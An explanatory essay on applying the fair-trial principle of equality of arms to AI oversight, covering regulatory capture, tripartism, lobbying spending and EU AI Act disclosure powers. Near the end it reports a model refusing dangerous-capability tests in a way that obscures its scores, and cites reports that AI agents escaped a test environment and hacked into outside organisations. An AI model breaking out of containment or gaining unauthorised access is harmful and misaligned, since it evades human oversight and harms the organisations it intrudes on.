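# Equal access to the means of AI oversight, and seats for civil society in AI governance

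## What does equality of arms mean in court and in AI oversight?

Equality of arms is the fair-trial principle that no party may be at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent in presenting its case. In Europe it is based on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees everyone a fair hearing when a tribunal decides on their civil rights and obligations or on a criminal charge against them. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the states that signed the Convention, has worked out much of what the principle requires.

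Oversight of artificial intelligence also involves parties of very unequal strength. A small number of companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that run on them. Regulators and civil society try to check what those companies do. Civil society here means organisations independent of government and business, such as human rights groups, consumer bodies, unions and public-interest researchers. The companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and regulators usually have more resources than any campaign group. Courts have long had to decide when such a gap makes a procedure unfair.

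### The test in court

The standard wording of equality of arms comes from a dispute over a credit limit. Dombo Beheer, a Dutch holding company, claimed that in December 1980 the manager of its local bank branch had orally agreed to raise its credit by 1.6 million guilders. The bank denied it. Only the branch manager and Dombo's managing director had attended the meeting. Dutch law at the time did not let a party testify in its own case, and the courts treated a managing director as the company itself. The branch manager did not hold that position at the bank, so he could testify. The Dutch appeal court heard the branch manager, refused to hear Dombo's managing director, and ruled that Dombo had failed to prove the agreement.

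In *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6 by five votes to four. It held that each side must have "a reasonable opportunity to present his case" and to give evidence, without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other side. Dombo's director and the bank's representative had negotiated on an equal footing, and the majority saw no reason why only the bank's representative should testify. Dombo had a right to a fair chance of proving its case, but no right to win it. The judges refused to compensate it for losing, because even if its director had testified, the Dutch court might have faced two opposing statements and believed the bank.

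Judges have found the same fault in other settings. legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms [ECHR]*, a summary of the case law, lists cases in which a party never received its opponent's appeal, a time limit ran against only one side, or the opponent had significantly better access to relevant information. The last of these is closest to AI oversight.

### Two campaigners against McDonald's

In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with a much wider gap between the parties. Helen Steel was a part-time bar worker on about £65 a week, and David Morris was an unwaged single father. Both were associated with London Greenpeace, a small campaign group with no link to Greenpeace International. In 1986 the group produced a six-page leaflet that accused McDonald's of, among other things, destroying rainforest, selling unhealthy food and exploiting children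 through advertising. McDonald's hired seven private investigators to infiltrate the group, and in 1990 it sued five people for libel. Three apologised, but Steel and Morris fought the case. English law required them to prove that the leaflet's factual claims were true, and legal aid did not cover defamation.

The trial took 313 court days, the longest in English legal history, with 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. McDonald's had senior and junior barristers experienced in libel, as well as solicitors and assistants, and the British government put the company's legal spending at more than £10 million. Steel and Morris had about £40,000 in donations. Lawyers working for free drafted their first pleadings, gave occasional advice, and represented them at five of the pre-trial hearings and on three occasions during the trial, but the two defendants acted alone for most of the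 proceedings. McDonald's paid about £750 a day for daily transcripts and at first gave the defendants free copies. It stopped when they refused to promise that they would use the transcripts only for the trial and would not publicise what witnesses had said in court. After that they bought cheaper copies that arrived three weeks late, which by their own account badly hampered their questioning of witnesses.

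They still proved some of the leaflet's claims, including that McDonald's exploited children in its advertising and was responsible for cruelty to some of the animals it used. They lost on others, and after an appeal Steel owed £36,000 and Morris £40,000.

To decide whether Steel and Morris had needed legal aid for a fair hearing, the Strasbourg judges considered what was at stake for the pair, how complex the law and procedure were, and how well they could represent themselves. The government had real arguments on the last point, because the pair were articulate and persistent and the English judges had helped them a great deal. The trial judge rephrased their questions to witnesses and relaxed the usual formalities, and the Court of Appeal did its own research to supplement their submissions. But the Strasbourg court found that neither this help nor the volunteers' was "any substitute for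 competent and sustained representation by an experienced lawyer". It thought the trial was so long partly because the defendants were inexperienced, and that a lawyer might have won some of the procedural rulings they lost.

The court found a breach of Article 6, and also of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. It held that even small and informal campaign groups must be able to carry on their activities effectively. A state that lets companies sue their critics for libel must therefore provide "a measure of procedural fairness and equality of arms".

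An earlier case shows that whether a trial without legal aid is fair depends on the circumstances, including how complex the case is. John McVicar, a journalist, had also defended a libel action in England without legal aid, and the court had found no breach. He had one main allegation to prove, the trial lasted just over two weeks, and a specialist libel solicitor had represented him before it began.

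The principle allows the two sides to have unequal resources. The court wrote that a state need not aim for "total equality of arms" and can choose how to satisfy the principle, such as by paying for the weaker side's lawyer or simplifying the procedure. The ruling did not require the state to give Steel and Morris £10 million. It also left multinationals free to sue for libel and kept the burden of proof on defendants. In a House of Lords debate a week after the judgment, the British government promised to review the effect of the ruling but would not commit to reviewing the libel laws as a whole (Hansard, 2005).

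### From the courtroom to AI

Equality of arms applies to AI oversight only by analogy, because Article 6 governs hearings before tribunals. It does not entitle regulators or campaign groups to an AI company's records or models. It would apply directly only if a dispute over AI reached a European court, for example if a developer sued its critics for libel. The test that carries over to AI oversight is whether each party has a reasonable opportunity to make its case or faces a substantial disadvantage.

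The parties in AI oversight are the developer, the regulator and civil society, and there are two gaps between them. One is the developer's advantage over the regulator, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* by comparing frontier models with older technologies. A regulator can crash a car or take a medical device apart, and public science helps to predict how such products will behave. Patents also require inventors to publish their methods. Developers of frontier models keep their methods as trade secrets, training a model costs tens of millions of dollars, and there is no settled science for predicting what it will do. Governments and the public therefore know mostly what companies have chosen to tell them. Hadfield was mostly describing mid-2025, and some legal duties to disclose have taken effect since.

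GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in its *Annual Report 2025* that decision-makers in industry, as well as in government and civil society, often lack essential information about what current AI systems can do. A developer may therefore be unable to answer a question about its own system, but it is better placed than anyone else to find the answer.

The other gap is the advantage that developers and regulators both have over civil society, and one of Hadfield's own proposals illustrates it. In 2023, she and two colleagues suggested that governments keep a register of frontier models. Developers would have to report the computing power and data used in training, the model's size, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its capabilities and risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was on the register, so the government could halt its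 use by suspending the entry. The reports would be confidential to the government, much as tax information is. Hadfield leaves transparency towards the public to other laws, which could operate alongside the register. On its own, the register would narrow the regulator's gap with the developer, but campaign groups would learn nothing new and would fall further behind the regulator, because it could not share the reports with them.

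Such a register is part of regulatory infrastructure, meaning the institutions, powers, records, tests and tools people use to make and enforce rules for AI. The term is related to, but more concrete than, Hadfield's "legal infrastructure", which she defines as "the constellation of actors, markets, norms, and institutions that produce legal outcomes". She argues that debates about AI law focus on the content of the rules and take the infrastructure behind them for granted. A rule that a model must not help anyone build a biological weapon achieves little if there is no test for it and nobody has the right to run one.

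Hadfield's most ambitious proposal is the regulatory market, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, such as a limit on a certain risk, and licensed private regulators would compete to turn it into technical requirements. Every developer would have to sign up with one of these regulators, and a regulator that missed the government's outcome could lose its licence. Hadfield intends this to address two problems. AI companies and industry-led standards bodies now largely decide how much risk is acceptable, and the science for measuring that risk barely exists. Her scheme gives roles to governments, developers and licensed regulators. A non-profit could hold a licence, but civil society has no role as a critic. By contrast, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's proposal, tripartism, would make public interest groups a third party to regulation.

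### The means of oversight, and a seat

Anyone who wants to oversee a frontier developer needs information, access to the models, money and staff, and rights to force an answer.

The most important information is the developer's own records of how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what went wrong. The courtroom equivalent is Steel and Morris's transcripts, and the parallel includes the condition of silence that McDonald's attached to them.

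Model access comes in degrees. With black-box access, an outsider can only send a model queries and read the replies. White-box access lets them inspect its internal workings and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Hadfield gives the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The auditor can send prompts and see how the model answers them, but does not learn how often real users write such things or which training steps and filters shaped the replies, and cannot easily tell whether the company has changed the model since. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the standards for who gets access as fragmented and set ad hoc by AI labs for different groups.

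The resources needed for oversight include computing power, because serious tests of large models use a lot of it. Katy Knight, in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, writes that a few companies control the technical talent, the computing and the capacity to evaluate models, while civil society groups struggle to get technical expertise. Knight runs a philanthropic foundation, and her article is an opinion piece that gives no figures. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with computing power can do the research that would hold the labs accountable.

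Rights to force an answer are powers to demand documents, to inspect, or to go to court. For civil society, they begin with standing, the legal right to bring a case or a formal complaint. Before the McDonald's trial, for example, Steel and Morris asked for the notes that the company's private investigators had made. McDonald's replied that there were none, which outside a courtroom would probably have ended the matter. During the trial, it emerged that the notes existed. The company then argued that legal privilege protected them, but the judge ordered it to hand them over with the irrelevant parts removed.

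A seat is a recognised place in a body that discusses or decides, such as an advisory board, a standards committee or a United Nations forum. Suppose a government committee has to advise on whether a chatbot is safe for children. A consumer group sits on the committee but has no test results and nobody who could run a test, so it can only comment on the developer's summary. A university team outside the committee has run thousands of trial conversations and found a serious fault, but the committee doesn't have to read its report. Either group might change the advice if it had both a seat and the means to test the chatbot.

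Steel and Morris had a seat in this sense. For 313 days they could speak, call witnesses and cross-examine, but they lacked the means to do it well.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a crisis of procedure, in which people affected by decisions have no real influence on them, and a crisis of structure, in which a few actors control the technology with limited oversight. Knight, writing before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, wanted people to judge the meeting by the lasting mechanisms it left behind rather than by its final declaration. Organizers can grant seats at a dialogue much faster than anyone can build the capacity to test a model, which takes years and requires funding.

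### Is regulation a contest at all?

The analogy is imperfect because a trial has two opposing sides and a neutral judge, whereas a regulator both investigates and decides. The Strasbourg court worded the test in the Dombo case for litigation between "opposing private interests". A regulator resembles the judge at least as much as the opponent, and it ought to have powers that companies lack, just as a judge has powers that a defendant lacks. The analogy fits civil society even less well. The court gave weight to Steel and Morris not having chosen to go to court and standing to lose a great deal of money, whereas a group that criticises an AI model has usually volunteered. Treating oversight as combat may also lead companies to tell a regulator less than they would if they saw it as a partner.

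Most of this is right, and it is a good reason not to copy trial procedure into regulation. But it doesn't address one of the main reasons for wanting equality of arms, which is that the court itself needs adequate advice from both sides, as Lord Borrie pointed out in the Lords debate on the McDonald's ruling. A regulator deciding about a frontier model has the same need. If only the developer can produce technical evidence, the regulator will decide on the developer's evidence, even if everyone involved is honest.

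The principle also applies where the parties are unequal by design, as in a criminal trial, where the state is far stronger than the accused. The prosecution must disclose all material evidence it holds, for or against the defendant. This duty falls on the party that has the information, which in AI oversight is mostly the developer. The principle also covers disputes between citizens and public authorities, and the Council of Europe's *Casebook on European fair trial standards in administrative justice* (2016) has a chapter on it.

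The objection does have force on the question of how much access fairness requires, and the contrast between McVicar's case and the McDonald's trial helps answer it. A group complaining about a misleading advertisement for a chatbot may need little more than the advertisement and somewhere to send the complaint. A group disputing a developer's claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon needs test results and someone qualified to read them, and may also need access to the model. Some of that material is dangerous to share, a difficulty courts have also faced in cases involving secret evidence.

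The state can also make the weaker side's task easier, which is the other route the Strasbourg court left open. Steel and Morris had to prove the leaflet true, allegation by allegation, and this took up much of those 313 days. If a developer had to show that its model was safe, its critics would only need the means to find flaws in that argument. That would still be demanding, but much less work than proving the danger themselves.

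## How do companies come to dominate AI rules, and can a third party stop it?

Even if the law made a developer prove its model safe, an official would have to decide whether the proof was good enough, and the developer would have strong reasons to influence that official. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. An official who talks to the same company every week, gets her technical evidence from it and might work there one day can sincerely come to share its view of what is reasonable.

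According to the best-known theory of capture, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules because licences and similar requirements keep new competitors out. People who accuse AI companies of seeking capture usually have this theory in mind. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as a policy that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. A good law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture. Capture in this sense is hard to prove because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. Experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for regulation.

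### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly about US policy on general-purpose AI. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy, could add to it, and then said which mattered most in AI.

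| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Remedies that Wei and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Let other groups in early, before officials draft anything |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 | Disclosure, stronger civil society |
| Influence over academia | 10 | Independent funding, computing power and data for researchers |
| Control of information | 9 | Duties to report, and checks on what companies report |
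| Deference to technical experts and executives | 7 | No specific remedy yet |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Disclosure, stronger civil society |

Agenda-setting means deciding what the argument is about. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or steered them towards some uses of AI and away from others, such as policing and surveillance. They also published their own safety policies, which some interviewees thought had become the starting point for regulation. One expert complained that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating a war with generals who produce all the statistics. Wei and colleagues add that voluntary policies can do good and that technical discussion often improves a rule.

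Control of information makes this easier. Interviewees pointed out that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed less about its GPT-4 model than about earlier ones. Universities might fill the gap, but they lack the computing power to study large models and often depend on companies for it. At a conference on fairness in computing, one researcher asked a small group of strong critics of corporate influence how many had ever had ties to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and a large share had. A company can benefit from such ties without changing anyone's opinion, by funding people who already agree with it.

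The experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Two of them independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, that would have helped the company.

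Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most did not think industry had captured US policy at that point. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much influence it had. The sample was small and not random, and some interviewees were referred by people the researchers knew. No government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts could only guess how companies would treat an enforcement agency.

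The experts had more confidence in some of the remedies in the table than in others. Most doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought nothing specific could be done about officials' deference to people they admire. Wei and colleagues put the most emphasis on building technical capacity in government and civil society, so that neither has to rely on the industry's experts.

### What companies have spent since

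The industry already dominated AI lobbying when Wei and colleagues wrote. They cite a finding that industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and that the total number of these lobbyists had more than doubled in a year. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

American spending on AI lobbying has grown a great deal since. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and their fourth-quarter earnings were 38% higher than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

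Frontier AI developers still spend less on lobbying than older technology companies, but they are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's federal lobbying at $1.6 million and OpenAI's at $1 million for the first quarter. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The totals companies report cover everything they lobby on, so only part of the money concerns AI rules.

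These sums show how hard companies are trying, but not whether they succeed or all want the same thing. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, backed opposing sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. According to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

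Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

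So the money bought few victories in close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a week before the vote that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on candidates in safe seats, who would have won without help but may remember who gave it. Other legislators will have noticed that a bill like Bores's can draw campaign spending against its sponsor. The call for stricter rules also came largely from a network that a developer helps to fund, so it is unclear who would speak for the public if that developer's interests changed.

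### Why regulators need to cooperate with firms

Regulation often works better when regulators and companies cooperate, so keeping them apart to prevent company dominance has a drawback. Industry can help a regulator avoid unintended consequences, and Reiss (2012) argues that scholars should find out when a close relationship serves the public, instead of calling every such relationship capture.

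*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) cites research on 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms than to prosecute them when they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. These conditions also make it easier for firms to capture the agency. Governments can guard against capture by rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion, but this makes cooperation harder. Frontier AI fits these conditions closely, with a handful of companies in one industry and a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for those companies.

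Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the stakes with a model of pollution control by the political scientist John Scholz. The firm can cooperate by pursuing the real aim of the rules, or it can evade them. The regulator can be flexible about minor violations or insist on every rule. The table shows how much pollution the firm removes each year and what it costs the firm, including penalties.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
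|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading whether the regulator is strict or flexible, and the regulator removes another 25 tons of pollution by being strict whether or not the firm evades. So if they meet only once, the firm evades, the regulator is strict, and 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million. Cooperation would have removed more pollution for less money. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two keep meeting, the regulator can escape it by playing tit for tat, which means being flexible until the firm cheats, then strict until the firm cooperates again. The firm cooperates because cheating now would bring strict enforcement later, which would cost it money.

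This only works if the regulator is willing to punish. Ayres and Braithwaite describe capture as a change in what the regulator cares about, so that it gives some weight to the firm's costs as well as to pollution. Suppose removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public. If the regulator gives the firm's costs 20% of the weight, being strict with a cheating firm scores 1.8 and being flexible scores 1.4, so it punishes. At 40%, which is above the tipping point of one third, being strict scores 0.6 and being flexible scores 0.8, so it doesn't punish.

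But some sympathy for the firm is useful. The same 40% stops the regulator from demanding another 25 tons from a firm that is already cooperating, which would cost the firm $2 million. Ayres and Braithwaite call it efficient capture when this sympathy turns a hostile relationship into a cooperative one, because both sides gain. They call it inefficient capture when a cooperative relationship turns into one where the firm cheats unpunished, and zero-sum capture when the regulator gives up fighting in a hostile relationship, although the public may well lose more than the firm gains. They want a regulator that is reasonable with cooperative firms and hard on cheats.

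### Adding a third player

Tripartism, which Ayres and Braithwaite first proposed in *Tripartism* (1991), adds a public interest group to this game. The group gets access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same standing to sue or prosecute under the law as the regulator.

Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and receives the inspection report. If the inspector fails to act on a danger, the representative can bring the enforcement action instead. By the time the book was published, most Australian states had moved in this direction. In AI, a consumer group with these rights could read a developer's test results, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the developer over the conditions for releasing a model,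 and go to court if the regulator ignored a violation. Hadfield's confidential register of frontier models would not give the group any of these rights.

Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to sue rarely, because lawsuits are expensive and negotiation gives a group more influence. But without the right to sue, a group gives the other negotiators little reason to listen to it. They also argue that a firm would have to win over every group as well as the regulator, since any one group could go to court. If each costs the same to capture, capturing four groups and a regulator costs the firm five times as much as capturing the regulator alone, for the same gain.

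### A worked illustration

A simpler model, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the watchdog group's information. Suppose a developer wants a regulator to accept weak safety evidence for a new model, and that this is worth G = $10 million to the developer. The developer can therefore offer the regulator up to $10 million in things the regulator values, such as future jobs or political support. If the watchdog exposes the deal, the regulator loses L = $25 million through scandal, dismissals and budget cuts. The watchdog detects the deal with probability p, so the regulator's expected loss is pL. Once pL is greater than G, which here means p is above 0.4, the developer can't offer enough to make capture worthwhile for the regulator.

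To detect a bad decision, the watchdog has to learn of it and then recognise that it was bad. If the watchdog learns of 80% of bad decisions and, with the developer's test results, recognises 75% of those, the probability of detection, p, is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The regulator's expected loss is then $15 million, more than the developer can offer.

Now suppose the developer persuades the regulator to treat the test results as trade secrets. The watchdog keeps its seat and its right to sue, but it sees only a published summary and recognises 25% of bad decisions. Then p falls to 0.2 and the expected loss falls to $5 million, so any offer between $5 million and $10 million leaves both the regulator and the developer better off.

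| Situation | p | pL | G | Does capture pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog has the test results | 0.6 | $15 million | $10 million | No |
| Watchdog has only the summary | 0.2 | $5 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Three watchdogs, each with p = 0.2 and separate evidence | 0.49 | $12.2 million | $10 million | No |
| Watchdog has the test results, but more is at stake | 0.6 | $15 million | $30 million | Yes |

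Three poorly informed groups can be as effective as one well-informed group, but only if they have separate evidence. If all three read the same company summary, they will tend to miss the same things, and p will stay close to 0.2. In the last row, even certain detection would not be enough, because the developer can offer more than the regulator stands to lose. The sums now at stake in frontier AI make that case worth taking seriously, and the remedy is heavier penalties.

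The illustration assumes a calculated bargain, but much capture doesn't involve one. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge this about their own model: officials often go easy on firms because they dislike conflict or have come to believe that what is good for the company is good for the country. Most of the channels that Wei and colleagues found work similarly. An official who sincerely accepts a developer's account of the risks has made no deal that a watchdog could expose. The watchdog can still help by giving her another account, but it needs its own evidence to do so.

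### If the group is captured, or too zealous

A company can also try to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is competition, which they call contestable guardianship. They expect long periods of apathy with an occasional revolt, in which members who learn that their leaders have become too lenient with the company vote them out, or leave and start a rival group. Only a few people need to read the reports for this to work. But members must get the information, and a confidentiality agreement between the group's leaders and the regulator would prevent that. Rivals are also a weak safeguard if they all rely on the same few companies for money or computing power, as many academics who study AI do.

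Ayres and Braithwaite worry more about zealous groups. Some groups attract combative people, and a campaign that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it settles. Scholz's research gives some support to this concern. He compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker, and that poor enforcement may cause complaints. They add that a right to complain is a very weak form of participation. Both points are fair, but they do not explain the finding or make it evidence for tripartism.

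Their main argument is that excluding groups makes them zealous. A group with no access to the facts cannot tell a firm that cooperates from one that cheats, so its best strategy is to attack both. In the worked illustration, suppose the watchdog also creates a scandal after 30% of honest decisions, costing the regulator the same $25 million. Staying honest then reduces the regulator's risk of scandal only from 60% to 30%, which is worth $7.5 million. The developer can offer $10 million, so capture pays again. A group that loses access to information is likely both to miss more bad decisions and to raise more false alarms.

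*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. In their book, Ayres and Braithwaite do accept that the third party will usually have private interests, and they would even let car rental firms defend the public's interest in reliable cars. By the same reasoning, businesses that buy AI models might make good critics of the developers, at least on reliability.

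### What happens when outsiders take part

US federal agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite anyone to comment, and then issue a final version with a response to the comments. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not. The larger the share of comments that came from business, the more influence business had.

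The study's results count against the idea that an equal right to speak gives equal influence. But it covers only a few dozen rules from a quarter of a century ago, and it cannot easily show whether agencies deferred to business or business sent better evidence. For a group without the means to produce evidence, the result is the same either way. The study also does not test tripartism. Commenters get no access to the regulator's files and no seat when it negotiates, and Ayres and Braithwaite designed their scheme for enforcing existing rules. They wrote that a single group would be too narrow a basis for making new ones.

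Comments also arrive late. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the period before a first draft might matter most, because it largely determines what the law will look like. Companies get another chance to influence important rules near the end, when a White House office reviews them. *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, summarises a study by Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee. They found that agencies changed their rules more when interest groups lobbied that office more, and that the process tended to favour business.

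Other research is more encouraging for civil society. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) analysed 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Congress now pays plenty of attention to AI, so businesses may have less of an advantage in AI rules than in obscure ones. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed by the Niskanen Center for *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. A consumer group, a union and a doctors' association may therefore have more influence on an AI rule if they comment together than if each comments alone.

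*Who has a say in Washington* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014) reports that policy historians often credit advocacy groups rather than businesses with significant policy changes, although businesses have many more lobbyists. But historians write mostly about changes that happened. A company that quietly prevents a law leaves them much less evidence, and Wei and colleagues' experts ranked the absence of regulation among the outcomes they feared most.

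Some American states, especially in the 1970s and 1980s, relied on independent government offices to represent the public when regulators set utility rates, which gave consumers much more than a right to comment. These consumer advocates are close to a permanent third party, with staff whose job is to argue against the company. Comparing states cannot easily show whether advocates lower bills, because voters who are angry about their bills may push a state both to create an advocate and to keep rates down. Comparing cases within one state has a similar weakness, because an advocate can choose to fight the cases it expects to win.

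Even good results there might not carry over to AI. A utility that wants higher rates has to submit its costs, and an advocate with a competent accountant can check the sums. An advocate questioning the safety of a frontier model would need the developer's test results and incident records, and would have no comparable accounts to start from.

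## What information about frontier AI can regulators and the public get?

AI developers used to be able to keep their test results and incident records private. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep a file on each one for regulators to inspect. Since January 2026, a Californian law has required the largest developers to publish some of their safety work and report some of it to the state. Neither law gives critics access to a developer's full records.

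The table shows what information different people in the EU can get about one frontier model released in late 2026. A high-risk product is an AI system for a use the AI Act treats as sensitive, such as hiring, credit or policing.

| Information about the model | AI Office | Authority for fundamental rights | Independent researcher | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of training and testing | On request | Only what reaches a high-risk product that uses the model | What the developer publishes | What the developer publishes |
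| Summary of the training data | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Reports of serious incidents | The developer must send them | Only some incidents involving high-risk products | No right | No right |
| Source code | On request, for an evaluation | No right | No right | No right |
| Data on how people use the model | On request | Only for a high-risk product | Only if the model is part of a very large platform or search engine | No right |

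### The file on each model

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer to keep technical documentation and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. An annex lists the contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the documentation must also describe how the developer tested the model for dangers and the results. Article 55 requires developers of such models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

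Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of documents about what it can and cannot do. The public gets only the summary of the training data. Under the AI Office's template, a large developer must name the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. This could help a newspaper find out whether a model was trained on its articles, but it is little use for judging whether the model is safe.

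Most leading Western developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Signatories send the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models. They publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce those risks.

According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), the Code names the stages at which a developer must disclose information, but largely lets the developer decide what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, when OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 Astra model could do dangerous things, the model sometimes refused. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That was the cautious choice, and OpenAI partly disclosed it. But a rival could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking score for an equally capable model, and a regulator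 with both files might not notice why the scores differed.

Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, and to have each developer explain what it decided at each one. This would be a small burden on developers, and it would give outside critics something specific to dispute even if the underlying records stayed confidential.

### From a request to a recall

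The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Three articles set out its powers, which it would normally use in order.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the demand's purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold talks with the developer first. A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to make a demand.

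If the answers are not enough, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

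These powers are strong on paper, but civil society has no formal part in using them. A consumer group can send the AI Office its concerns, but it cannot formally request a demand for information, as the scientific panel can, and it has no right to read the reply.

### The first requests, and an argument about testing

The AI Office used Article 91 within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the scientific panel on 9 October 2026 that the office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The office asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

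Virkkunen did not name the companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the Commission was investigating both after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations during the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report.

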